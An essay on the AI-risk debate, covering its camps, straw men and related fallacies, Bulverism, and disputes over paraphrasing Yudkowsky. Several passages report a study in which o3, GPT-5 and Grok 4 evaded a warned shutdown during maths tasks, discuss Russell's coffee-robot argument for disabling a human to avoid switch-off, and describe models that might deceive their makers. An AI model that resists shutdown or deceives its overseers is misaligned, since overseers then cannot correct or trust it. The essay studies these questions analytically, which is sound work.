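# Straw men, accusations of bias, and how to argue about AI risk on the merits

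## The dispute over AI risk, and the difference between the question and the people

People who build, study and regulate artificial intelligence disagree about how dangerous it may become. Some think that AI systems more capable than any human could escape control and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Others consider this improbable or confused, or think it draws attention away from worse problems. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of such a catastrophe, or "p(doom)", at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, considers it effectively zero. When views differ this much, it is tempting to look for faults in one's opponents before examining their arguments.

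For years the dispute was mostly confined to web forums and academic papers, but by the end of 2026 it had reached governments. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three bills under discussion in the US Congress would create a regulator with power to block dangerous models. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) covers a further proposal, which would outlaw AI that exceeds human intelligence. Legislators now have to decide whom to believe, while 64 per cent of the public think AI has been developing "too fast", according to a September poll cited in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

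### Four positions

"The worried" is a neutral name for those who think advanced AI poses a serious risk of catastrophe. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has long argued this case, says in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the field is trying to build AI far smarter than all humans, that nobody knows how to do that safely, and that with current methods it would go "catastrophically wrong". Many of the worried also hold a more specific view, which Williams (2026) breaks into parts in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. They expect that within a few years AI systems will do most of the work of building better AI systems, that this feedback will quickly produce systems beyond the ablest people at virtually every cognitive task, and that the world will change radically very soon after that. Williams notes that each part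 combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale, so a reader can accept the direction and doubt the speed. Some of the worried work in the industry, including Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four.

The sceptics doubt that advanced AI poses such a risk. The fullest statement of their case is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but took decades to do it, because new methods have to be turned into products and people have to adopt them. They see AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. The psychologist Steven Pinker attacks the notion of superintelligence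 more directly. In a passage that Alexander quotes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker argues that any intelligent system is a mechanism good at some problems and poor at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander, who is worried about AI, answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that later models will eventually pass the human level, and that he needs no more precise notion of intelligence than that.

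Other people put present harms first. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* focuses on who controls the infrastructure, who approves deployment, who checks the outputs and who is accountable when something fails. An unreliable system with access, authority and too little oversight can do major harm without any ambitions of its own. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) points to data centres and AI weapons, and to executives who grow rich while the public argues about the apocalypse. Someone could take existential risk seriously and still think regulators should deal first with the harms already under way.

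Those who fear regulation more than AI have at least two different reasons. LeCun told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", since AI will come to mediate everything people read and hear. President Trump stresses the race with China and fears that the United States will have too little power, and he has signed orders to limit what the states may regulate. The ITWeb columnist also fears that large companies will capture the regulators, but concludes that oversight of those companies should be tighter.

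### Why two camps are too few

Press accounts usually reduce the dispute to a contest. Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026) presents opponents in pairs, such as Amodei, who warns that AI could wipe out humanity, and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who calls that nonsense. An earlier dispute divided people differently. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures, but also sharp criticism from researchers who work on the dangers of AI, who said it dwelt on speculative risks and passed over harms the industry was already causing.

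Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) start from that episode in *Views on AI aren't binary*. They capitalize "Ethics" and "Alignment" to mark the two sides as caricatures they do not endorse. In these caricatures, the Ethics side cares about bias, inequality and the treatment of workers, attributes these problems to society, and regards the excitement about AI as hype. The Alignment side cares about extinction caused by a machine whose goals do not match ours, sees that as a technical problem, and thinks the excitement is justified.

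Ethics people see the Alignment side as an insular group, mostly highly educated white men, who assign probabilities to catastrophes without evidence and attract money needed by people AI already harms. In this view, they worry about extinction because it is the one AI harm likely to reach people like them. Alignment people see the Ethics side as dismissing the danger without sound arguments, resorting to pejoratives, and working on minor problems while a catastrophe approaches.

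Bristow and colleagues see several problems with the division. Both sides want robust regulation and support many of the same policies. People also disagree about many other things, including whether AI will soon do most paid work, whether openly released models are dangerous, and how far anyone can steer the technology. Libertarians, open-source developers, investors and the movement for faster development known as "e/acc" fit neither caricature. The two popular versions of the division also leave out different people. "Doomers" against "boosters" has no obvious place for someone who cares chiefly about biased hiring software, while "Ethics" against "Alignment" has none for someone who wants the state to stay out.

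Field's survey found two camps, but they are only loosely defined. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and the 111 who answered fell into two clusters, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Field linked two beliefs wherever their correlation reached 0.25, which is modest. And 43 per cent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, while 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. If the same people answered both items, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both. Only about one in ten people replied, so the percentages are a poor guide to experts at large, but they do show that it is not odd to hold both views.

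Narayanan, whose essay with Kapoor is the sceptics' standard text, argued in a September 2026 note that Anthropic's figures on AI-led research do not imply an approaching intelligence explosion, because delegating tasks is far from automating a whole process, and automating a process does not necessarily speed up progress. Yet many people worried about AI risk would agree with his view, in the same note, that fully closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people in the process, is a more important target for regulation than the computing power used in training.

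### The question, the people, and what a listener can check

Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a bridge will carry a forty-tonne lorry. The strength of the steel belongs to the object level, which is the question in dispute. The meta level is talk about the dispute or about the motives, competence, tone or allegiance of the people in it, such as pointing out that one engineer works for the haulage company or loses his temper in meetings.

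Suppose one engineer hands over her calculation. She has given an argument, and anyone with the training can check it without knowing anything about her. If she says only that she has built bridges for thirty years and this one will hold, she has given testimony, a claim that the listener accepts because of who makes it. Testimony is often all a layman can use, and there is nothing wrong with relying on it. But a listener deciding whether to take her word has good reason to consider her employer and her record, which have no bearing on whether her calculation is correct.

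Much of what the public hears about AI risk is testimony. Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that "many of the most knowledgeable people in the world say we cannot control" the technology, a reason to worry that depends on who those people are. Scher similarly told TVW that the median view among AI researchers surveyed by the group AI Impacts is "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". A claim like this needs to be checked against the survey before anyone weighs the researchers' authority. According to Field, roughly 40 per cent of AI Impacts' respondents gave catastrophic outcomes a chance above 10 per cent, which would put the median at 10 per cent or lower.

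The question and the people are often mixed together. The economist Noah Smith describes a case in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported on Anthropic's internal progress and guessed that perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration was due to AI itself. METR gave its reasoning, which outsiders can follow, but some of the data are private, so they have to trust METR and Anthropic for the numbers.

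How people argue about AI risk is a legitimate subject in its own right. Bristow and colleagues call their concern "meta-level" and decline to discuss the underlying ethical issues. But it is a mistake to treat a remark about the people in the dispute as an answer to the question they are disputing. This happens easily, as the complaints of Ethics show. Bristow and colleagues group them under five headings, and only one, on flawed empirical bases, is mainly about the evidence. Disagreement about the question also affects how each side sees the other. Bristow and colleagues think one cause of the quarrel is an object-level disagreement over how likely uncontrollable AI agents are, and that this affects whether each side believes the other is arguing in good faith. Someone who thinks the danger is negligible, for example, will naturally wonder why anyone would claim to fear it.

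### One argument and four replies

People worried about AI make a short argument that can illustrate the difference between the question and the people: a capable system with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off. The argument rests on the thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and continued operation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined such a means as one that raises an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) repeats the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the argument: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

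Instrumental convergence is important to people worried about AI risk, but in Field's table 63 per cent of the experts had never heard of it or knew only the name. (He writes in his abstract that only 21 per cent had ever heard of it, which does not match the table.) The idea is also far from enough to show that AI would be catastrophic. In Tarsney's account, the worried must also argue that developers could not be confident they had trained out the tendency to seek power before release, and that a superhuman system seeking power would endanger humanity.

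Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the argument assumes the system has only one goal, or that staying on serves all its goals. It may have several, possibly including respect for what people want. Even if staying on would help with the coffee, that does not show the system would resist shutdown unless we also know what else it values and how much. Thorstad adds that an argument for catastrophe needs systems that resist shutdown even when their own actions are about to cause a catastrophe, and a great many goals would be harder to achieve in a ruined world.

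People worried about AI risk can respond with evidence. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, found a way to continue between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply cut this to 2 per cent in o3 and to zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2 per cent. Thorstad accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but not that this finding extends to catastrophic cases. The task was harmless, it was one study, the resistance that persisted came largely from one model, and researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance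 in three models by explaining more clearly how to comply.

Some mathematical results also support the worry. In simple models of an agent that moves between rooms, the policies that do best on average across goals tend to avoid the shutdown state, because it closes off every other option. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that this would lead to catastrophe only if the agents regarded the complete disempowerment of humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown. Tarsney finds at least some truth in the instrumental convergence thesis and expects it to predict behaviour best for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly concludes that the philosophical criticisms do not remove the concern but change what the evidence has to show. That seems right, and the next questions are what else these systems value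 and whether they still resist shutdown despite clear instructions when the stakes are high.

Another reply, invented here but of a common type, is that a computer cannot be afraid to die because it is not alive. Neither life nor fear is part of the argument it answers. A chess program avoids checkmate without dreading it. The reply attacks a straw man, a distorted version of the real position, though in this case people worried about AI have made the mistake easier. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a piece by two sceptics, observes that many alarming claims were phrased in terms of machine consciousness and desires, and that critics used the wording to dismiss the claims. The sceptics see little sign that AI agents act of their own volition, but they still hold that software can do terrible damage without being self-aware.

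Other replies explain why someone makes the argument instead of addressing it. The standfirst of Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* calls the danger "a story imposed by the AI industry itself". That may be true as history, and it would matter to anyone who had accepted the danger on the industry's word, but it doesn't address any premise of the switch-off argument. C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for assuming that someone is wrong and going straight to explaining why they believe it. People worried about AI do this too when they answer one of Huang's arguments by pointing out that he sells the chips.

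The last kind of reply is that only cranks believe in AI risk. In *Will AI Kill You?*, Singal describes a politer form of this reply, which he calls the Weirdo Argument. Many people in AI safety belong to unusual subcultures with unconventional domestic arrangements, and critics use this as a shortcut for discounting their claims. Singal says he is a donor to one of those movements and may be biased in its favour. His point holds regardless, because people's living arrangements have no bearing on whether a machine with a goal would let someone switch it off.

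Sceptics' arguments can be treated the same way. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot overcome them just by improving its own design. Some readers took their point to be "nothing to see here, move along", and they had to explain that it never was. An opponent could also call them deniers or say that they have a book to sell. To answer their argument, an opponent would have to name one of these limits and describe how a more capable system could get past it.

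## The straw man and its relatives

Someone who answers the switch-off argument by saying that computers cannot fear death has refuted a claim that is not part of the argument. Philosophers of argument have identified closely related mistakes, including one that a critic can make while quoting an opponent word for word.

### Misstating, selecting and inventing

Oswald and Lewiński (2014), in *Pragmatics, cognitive heuristics and the straw man fallacy*, define the straw man as misrepresenting a position in order to refute it. *Don’t Feed The Trolls* (2014), a conference paper on the fallacy and its variants, has a simple example. Philo reports that many people want the American Philosophical Association to amend its job interviews, which are expensive and stressful. Sophia answers that completely abandoning the system is hardly desirable. She may be right, but she has given no reason against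 amending it.

In *Two Forms of the Straw Man* (2006), the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin added a form called the weak man, in which the critic selects a weak argument from the other side instead of distorting one. Skeptic Ink's *The use and misuse of straw men in argumentation* (2014) explains that the critic may report the argument exactly as its author meant it, but wrongs everyone on that side with a better one. In an example from *Don’t Feed The Trolls*, Serenity defends local food because it needs less petroleum-based fertilizer, travels a shorter distance and supports local farms. Archer replies that the fuel saved in transport is tiny and that the whole movement is therefore ludicrous.

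Archer doesn't misquote anyone, and he may well be right about the fuel. His mistake is to draw a conclusion about the whole movement from the fuel alone, since the fertilizer and the farms are separate reasons. Critics often leave that conclusion unstated and their listeners draw it themselves, because people assume that someone who answers only one argument has picked the one that matters.

Whether a critic can fairly attack only the weakest part of an opposing case depends on how the case is built. Refuting the weakest of several independent reasons leaves the others intact, but if an argument needs all its premises, the critic can fairly go straight to the weakest one. The case for an AI catastrophe is usually of the second kind, so a sceptic can fairly attack a single premise, provided the people worried about catastrophe actually need it for their argument.

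*Straw man* (Aikin and Casey, 2017) lists another form, the hollow man, in which the critic invents a silly position, attributes it to a vaguely described group and refutes it. The usual sign is a phrase such as "some say". In 2012, for example, the columnist Peggy Noonan made up a speech for "some left-wing men" who supposedly think that supporting abortion rights entitles them to insult women. Because she named nobody, no one could reply that he had never said it, and her readers were left to suppose that the other side was full of such people.

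All of these moves have honest uses. Logic textbooks contain many invented arguments that few sensible people would make, so that students can practise on them. In a debate, it can help to refute a popular bad argument before turning to the good ones. *Don't Feed The Trolls* therefore treats these moves as fallacious when a speaker uses them to close the discussion too early or to make opponents look incompetent without good grounds.

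### A lust for domination

*Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022) is an exchange between the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and Pinker about how far language models could go. Aaronson asked readers to imagine an AI that thinks as Einstein did, only a thousand times faster. Pinker answered with his usual point that intelligence is a set of mechanisms. He wrote that treating it as a substance one can have more of encourages bad extrapolations from humans, such as "imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". Aaronson had not suggested that an AI would develop such a desire, and Pinker did not name anyone who had.

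LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had made a similar point in a 2019 *Scientific American* article, "Don't Fear the Terminator". They wrote that intelligence no more generates a drive for domination "than horns do". When LeCun shared the article on Facebook, Stuart Russell and others challenged him. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the thread.

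Russell's reply set his coffee argument in a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions to maximize its reward. Here the agent is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A person might switch the agent off, and the agent has a button that disables the person. Russell pointed out that the best policy is to press the button, even though nobody has given the agent hatred, a desire for power or a survival instinct.

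Simple algebra makes it easier to see what Russell had proved. Suppose the coffee is worth 1, and *p* is the probability that the person switches the agent off before it delivers. If the agent leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, it gets 1, so it presses however small *p* is. Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they retaliate. If pressing the button ruins the plan with probability *r*, the agent presses only if *r* is smaller than *p*. LeCun objected that any sane designer would include safeguards in the objective. If harming a person also reduces the agent's reward by *h*, it presses only if *r* + *h* is smaller than *p*. Russell said his point could not be addressed because it was simple mathematics. That is true of his model, in which *r* and *h* are zero, but we cannot use mathematics to determine how large they will be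 in a real system.

The full argument for catastrophe needs several further steps, and the thread contains objections to each of them.

| Step in the argument | Objection in the thread |
|---|---|
| A capable system pursues a goal in the real world. | LeCun: essentially no AI system is autonomous (in 2019), and nobody has a good design for one. |
| Shutdown would stop it reaching the goal, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. | LeCun: the reason disappears once the robot has delivered the coffee, and derived aims are weaker than built-in ones. |
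| No risk it runs, and nothing else it values, outweighs that reason. | Zador: people would retaliate. LeCun: designers would add safeguards. |
| People do not correct its objective in time. | LeCun: people can update objectives, as Facebook did when it stopped maximizing clicks. |
| It is powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. | LeCun: machines are physically vulnerable, and a specialized defensive machine would beat a rogue one. |

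No step mentions a wish to dominate, so showing that intelligence does not produce one does not address the argument. The objections on the right do address it, and some are good. (Time has weakened the remark about autonomy the most, since AI agents now carry out long tasks by themselves.) LeCun was therefore attacking a straw man in his article but not in most of the thread, where he stated the coffee argument himself and answered it. He returned to the straw man once, after Russell explained that the danger has nothing to do with emotions. LeCun replied that it misses the point to argue that emotions of survival "will inevitably lead to dangerous behavior".

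The sceptics are partly right. Pinker holds that goals have to be built into a system because intelligence alone does not supply them, and Russell's argument assumes the same. The coffee robot also has no love of power for its own sake, which makes it easier to deal with than a tyrant. It would stop the person only while this helped with the coffee and the benefit outweighed the penalty, so designers can change its behaviour by changing the penalties. LeCun is right that the robot's motive ends when it delivers the coffee, though this is less reassuring for a goal that is never finished, such as making as much money as possible on the stock market, which a commenter named Elliot Olds proposed.

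Pinker's best objection comes in the next sentence, where he mocks the scenario in which an AI is given one "preposterously generic single goal", such as curing cancer, and causes havoc in pursuing it. His reason, which resembles Thorstad's, is that an intelligent system trades off several goals. People worried about AI do describe such scenarios, and Russell's robot is an example. They can reply that the single goal is a simplification and that a system with many goals may still leave out something people care about. They then have to support that claim, as Russell did when he pointed out that Facebook had run on the wrong objective. LeCun took the same episode as evidence that people notice such mistakes and fix them.

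Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, said the disagreement in the thread was about whether people can handle the problem of machines whose values differ from ours. He thought LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success and Russell might not. *Review of Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun* finds good points on both sides but warns that the thread may disorient a newcomer, because "confusion hangs thick in the air".

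### An invented spokesman

People worried about AI risk have faced the same complaint, most notably over *'Empiricism!' as Anti-Epistemology*, a dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, a Spokesperson for a firm called Ponzi Pyramid Incorporated promises investors 144 per cent of their money back after two years, because every past investor who withdrew after two years got that much. He dismisses all doubts as mere theory. His opponent, the Epistemologist, answers that nobody has observed the future payments or the rule connecting them to past ones. An honest fund growing by 20 per cent a year would have produced the same record (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44), but so would a fraud that pays early investors with later investors' money. Telling them apart requires thinking about how funds and frauds work.

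Yudkowsky then applies this to AI. A member of the "AI-permitting faction" argues that present models are mostly pleasant and have not wiped anyone out, so future ones will behave as well. In reply, a character called the Listener imagines early models that are too limited to plan against people, then somewhat more capable ones that companies train to stop saying alarming things, and eventually models clever enough to show their makers what the makers want to see. Good behaviour from these last models, the Listener argues, would be weak evidence of what they would do once they could win.

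The logical point is sound, but readers disagreed about whom it refutes. One reviewer of Yudkowsky's dialogue called it the best rebuttal he knew of an argument that had been "going around in the public discourse", though he accepted some of the complaints that Yudkowsky had presented a weak man as fully representative of the other side. Another reviewer said he could not find anyone making the argument in 2024. When he asked an AI model for examples, the first concrete one was a 2015 remark by the computer scientist Andrew Ng that fearing killer robots is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But Ng was arguing that the worry was premature, not that a good record guarantees good behaviour.

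These reviewers accuse Yudkowsky of different things. If someone prominent makes the argument, it may be a weak man, and if nobody does, it is a hollow man. One attributed quotation would have settled which it is, but the dialogue has none.

Its defenders can say that an invented speaker is a fair way to teach a pattern of reasoning, as in a logic textbook. That defense works well for the Ponzi scheme, which stands for no particular party, but less well for the part about AI, where Yudkowsky gives the bad argument to a whole faction and the Listener calls it "stupid". A reader could easily conclude that optimists have no better argument.

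They do have a better argument that sounds similar. If today's models had turned out very hard to steer, constantly misreading instructions and exploiting gaps in their training, everyone would have taken this as a bad sign for later models. So the relative ease of steering them must be at least a small good sign. The Listener's stages are a reason to give that sign little weight, because a model that can deceive its makers differs from one that cannot, but it should still count for something. Yudkowsky leaves room for this when the Epistemologist admits that simple extrapolation from data is sometimes wiser than long chains of reasoning. He would have avoided most of the trouble by saying in the AI part that he was refuting one bad argument and not the more careful arguments that resemble it.

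### Airstrikes and "violence"

A paraphrase is harder to judge when its target really did write something shocking. On 29 March 2023 TIME published an article by Yudkowsky about the open letter that asked for a six-month pause. He had not signed the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He expected that if anyone built superhuman AI under present conditions, it would kill everyone on Earth. He therefore wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and a system for tracking all sales of GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement was building a large GPU cluster, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted diplomats to make clear that preventing extinction by AI was "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange",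 and that nuclear-armed allies would run some risk of such an exchange to stop large training runs.

Some readers wrongly took him to be proposing nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. In a note of 31 March he explained that he meant the risk of a nuclear-armed country retaliating after a conventional strike. He also said he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first, and nothing in the article contradicts either statement.

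The headline of Vice's *AI theorist says nuclear war preferable to developing advanced AI* is closer to Yudkowsky's text than his note suggests. In the note, he quoted his own sentence with an ellipsis in place of the words that rank preventing AI extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange. But the headline omits his reason. He thinks building such an AI means that everybody dies, and anyone who believed that would prefer a war with survivors.

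The most persistent paraphrase is that Yudkowsky "called for violence". The claim resurfaced in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Liron Shapira, who hosts a debate show about AI risk and belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, said the attacker had joined the group's online chat and written about thirty messages. When he hinted at taking matters into his own hands, Shapira said, other members told him clearly that this was not what they did. Shapira invited anyone who traced the attack to Yudkowsky's article to debate him, and Steven Balik, an activist short seller, accepted. Balik said Yudkowsky was "calling for bombing stuff" and called him an "esoterrorist". When Shapira objected, Balik fell back on saying that if Yudkowsky was going to mention airstrikes, he would use the word, though mentioning airstrikes is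 much less than calling for them.

There is still a serious case for Balik's paraphrase. An airstrike on a data centre destroys property and may well kill the people inside, and Yudkowsky told governments to be willing to carry one out. In a note of 30 March he insisted on honesty about the consequences, and wrote that an effective treaty may mean "a shooting war that kills people outright". He argued in his defence that ordinary speech distinguishes lawful force from violence, so nobody calls taxation violent even though the police enforce it. But that defence is weakest where the article is most extreme, on strikes against countries that never signed the treaty. Those countries have not agreed to its terms, and it is far from obvious what law would permit others to bomb them.

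The argument against the paraphrase is that it misleads people. In the week after a firebombing, they will take "he called for violence" to mean that he encouraged people to attack their enemies. Yudkowsky was addressing governments about a policy they would announce in advance to deter anyone from building the data centre. Nothing in the article invites private citizens to do anything violent. People who support a military alliance also want governments to be willing to bomb someone under certain conditions, and we don't normally say that they call for violence.

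The second case is stronger because the phrase, though defensible word by word, leaves most listeners with a false belief about who is supposed to attack whom. A fair summary takes only a few more words: Yudkowsky wants governments to be willing to bomb data centres that break a worldwide ban, even in countries that never agreed to it. Both his critics and his admirers ought to be able to accept that summary, which is still alarming enough for a critic's purposes.

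His admirers should use it too, because their own version is often inaccurate. Shapira said the article was "just" about a treaty and what to do when somebody violates it. Futurism, which was not defending Yudkowsky, also wrote of what should happen to anyone who "violates" the future rules. Yet a country cannot violate a treaty it never joined. When a reader made this objection in the forum discussion *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, Yudkowsky agreed that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that such a strike would be "extraordinary", though he cited Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981 as a precedent. *Don’t Feed The Trolls* calls what Shapira did an "iron man", which means replacing someone's position with one that is easier to defend. One harm is that critics who read the original correctly then look as if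 they attacked a straw man.

People can oppose the proposal as Yudkowsky wrote it. In another discussion titled *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, a reader who put the risk of ruin at about 1 per cent said that the plan was deranged at that level but would be reasonable above 50 per cent. Someone replied that even 1 per cent of eight billion people is 80 million. Another reader argued that if only very advanced AI can cure ageing, a thirty-year ban would cause between 1.9 and 3.8 billion deaths. That figure depends on a very uncertain assumption, but the argument is an objection to the policy itself, so Yudkowsky could not answer it by complaining that he had been misquoted.

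### How people do this without meaning to

People can misstate each other's views without meaning to, because each side holds several. Among those worried about AI, Yudkowsky thinks that death is the obvious outcome, while Bengio said in 2019 that it was unclear whether people could solve the problem but reasonable to hope they would. A sceptic who has met only one of these views will attribute it to everyone who is worried. It will probably be the more dramatic one, since people pass on dramatic claims more readily than careful ones. The worried have the same difficulty with sceptics, some of whom think that powerful AI is far away and others that it will be easy to control.

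Short formats make this worse. An article of a few thousand words on AI policy was reduced to the word "airstrikes", and for many people LeCun and Zador's essay was reduced to a line about the Terminator. Even a long exchange can go badly on the wrong platform. One reader who admired the thread between LeCun and Russell still called Facebook comments a terrible format for public debate.

Vocabulary also causes misunderstandings. Field found that many experts do not know the term "instrumental convergence", and the plainer words are misleading too. When Russell says that a machine will have "self-preservation", he means that staying switched on is useful for almost any task. Most people use the word for an instinct, and LeCun likewise wrote of the robot's "self-preservation instinct". He could then answer, correctly, that engineers need not build in such an instinct.

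People also misread each other because they work differently. *Debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russell and more* includes a comment by a reader who sees LeCun as someone who tinkers, fixes problems as they turn up and forms a theory afterwards, while Russell wants a theory he believes in before he builds. If the reader is right, LeCun would hear an argument about a robot with no safeguards as a claim that engineers are idiots. He did take it roughly that way, writing that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to build such a machine. Russell would hear a promise to add safeguards later as a refusal to think about the problem.

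Audiences correct few of these errors. *Fooling the Victim* (2021) endorses the common view that in a typical straw man, the person fooled is not the person misrepresented. LeCun knows his own views, but people who hear about them from an opponent usually do not, and as Aikin and Casey point out, people can detect a misrepresentation only if they know the correct version.

### Checking a summary

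Readers can partly make up for this by asking who holds the view being summarized, where and in what words they stated it, and whether they would accept the summary as theirs. If no one is named, the target may be a hollow man. A summary that misstates what a named opponent said is a straw man.

People sometimes reject an accurate summary of their view because it embarrasses them, and they may accept a flattering one that leaves out the awkward part. It is better to ask them which of their own words the summary gets wrong. A weak man is a poor argument that somebody really did make, so it will pass all of these checks. One also has to ask whether the opponents have a better argument that would survive the refutation.

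Russell's own account of LeCun is a good one to test this on. He told *Vanity Fair* that LeCun "keeps saying" there is no reason for machines to have any self-preservation instinct, and that people had explained the mistake to him "in very simple terms". The account names LeCun and has a source, since LeCun had told the BBC that engineers would not build robots with human drives such as self-preservation. But LeCun did not accept that he had missed the argument, and he could point out that Russell's account omitted his view that designers would include safeguards and correct the objective when it went wrong. Near the end of the thread, LeCun described the disagreement in terms Russell could have worked with, as one about the risk of accidentally building systems with "badly-designed and (somehow) un-modifiable objectives" that are powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence.

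## Explaining an opponent's view by bias or motive

A critic can summarize an opponent's view in terms the opponent would accept and still not answer it, explaining instead why someone would hold it. In the dispute over AI risk, people say that those who worry are traumatized or want attention, and that the sceptics can't face the truth or have careers to protect. Some of these explanations may be correct, but they are much weaker evidence about the danger than the people who offer them suppose.

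### Ezekiel Bulver

In an essay of the 1940s, C. S. Lewis named the habit "Bulverism" after its imaginary inventor, Ezekiel Bulver. A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) retells the story. As a small boy, Ezekiel hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother answers that he says so because he is a man. Ezekiel concludes that instead of refuting an opponent, he can assume the opponent is wrong and explain the error.

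The example works well because the father is stating a theorem. He may have raised the subject only because he enjoys correcting his wife, but anyone can check the theorem with a ruler.

In a passage that Futility Closet (2023) quotes, Lewis tells people to find out first, on purely logical grounds, which arguments fail. "Afterwards, if you like," they may look for the psychological causes of the error. He complains that people start with the causes and never get to the argument.

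Several related mistakes are easy to confuse with this one. Suppose an engineer at an AI company argues that a system can't stop people from switching it off if it has no access to its own power supply. Dismissing her argument because she got the idea from a novel is the genetic fallacy, judging a claim by where it came from. Dismissing it because the company pays her salary is a circumstantial ad hominem, rejecting a claim because of the speaker's interests or situation. Warning the audience beforehand that people from that company will say anything is poisoning the well, since listeners will discount her argument before they hear it.

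The Bulverist assumes that the engineer is wrong and cites the novel or the salary to explain why. An online note titled *Bulverism* therefore describes the move as the genetic fallacy combined with circular reasoning. It is also an effective distraction, because the engineer will probably start defending her integrity, and the audience may not notice that nobody has found a fault in what she said about the power supply.

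### From "biased" to "false"

People rarely write out the reasoning behind such a reply, but it usually goes like this:

1. They believe V because of bias B.
2. Beliefs produced by B are unreliable.
3. So V is false.

A critic might say that fear explains an opponent's view that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, or that professional pride explains an opponent's view that people will keep AI under control.

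Critics can easily show that someone has a motive for a belief, but they seldom prove that the motive produced it, which is much harder. A person who is frightened of AI may have become frightened by reading the arguments, in which case the belief caused the fear. The critic needs some reason to think the person would have believed otherwise without the bias. One way to find out is to look at people who don't share it. If calm people who have studied the same arguments reach the same conclusion, fear doesn't do much to explain the conclusion.

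The second step depends on the definition of a bias, which is an error that leans in one direction. An introduction on Read the Sequences, a site that collects Yudkowsky's essays, illustrates this with an urn of seventy white balls and thirty red ones. Someone who draws ten balls to estimate the number of reds may get four instead of three by bad luck, but luck matters less the more she draws. But if the white balls are heavier and sink to the bottom, she will tend to draw too many reds, and drawing more may not help.

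But even from the second urn she will sometimes draw exactly three reds. Knowing the direction of a bias also doesn't tell us its size. If fear makes someone put the chance of catastrophe at 15 per cent when the evidence supports 10, he is biased, but 10 per cent is still very high.

The third step doesn't follow even if the first two are true. Suppose a listener puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent and then learns that a certain researcher is worried. Suppose also that she is so anxious that she would be 90 per cent likely to worry whether or not the danger was real. Her worry is then no evidence either way, and he should stay at 10 per cent. He could go lower only if she were more likely to worry when there was no danger than when there was, and few biases work like that. If he had already gone up to 25 per cent because she was worried, learning about her anxiety should take him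 back to 10 but no lower.

At most, proving that someone is biased shows that their belief in a view is no evidence for it. If an anxious researcher has also given an argument for the view, her anxiety is a good reason to check whether she left anything out, but it isn't a flaw in the argument.

### What a sound debunking needs

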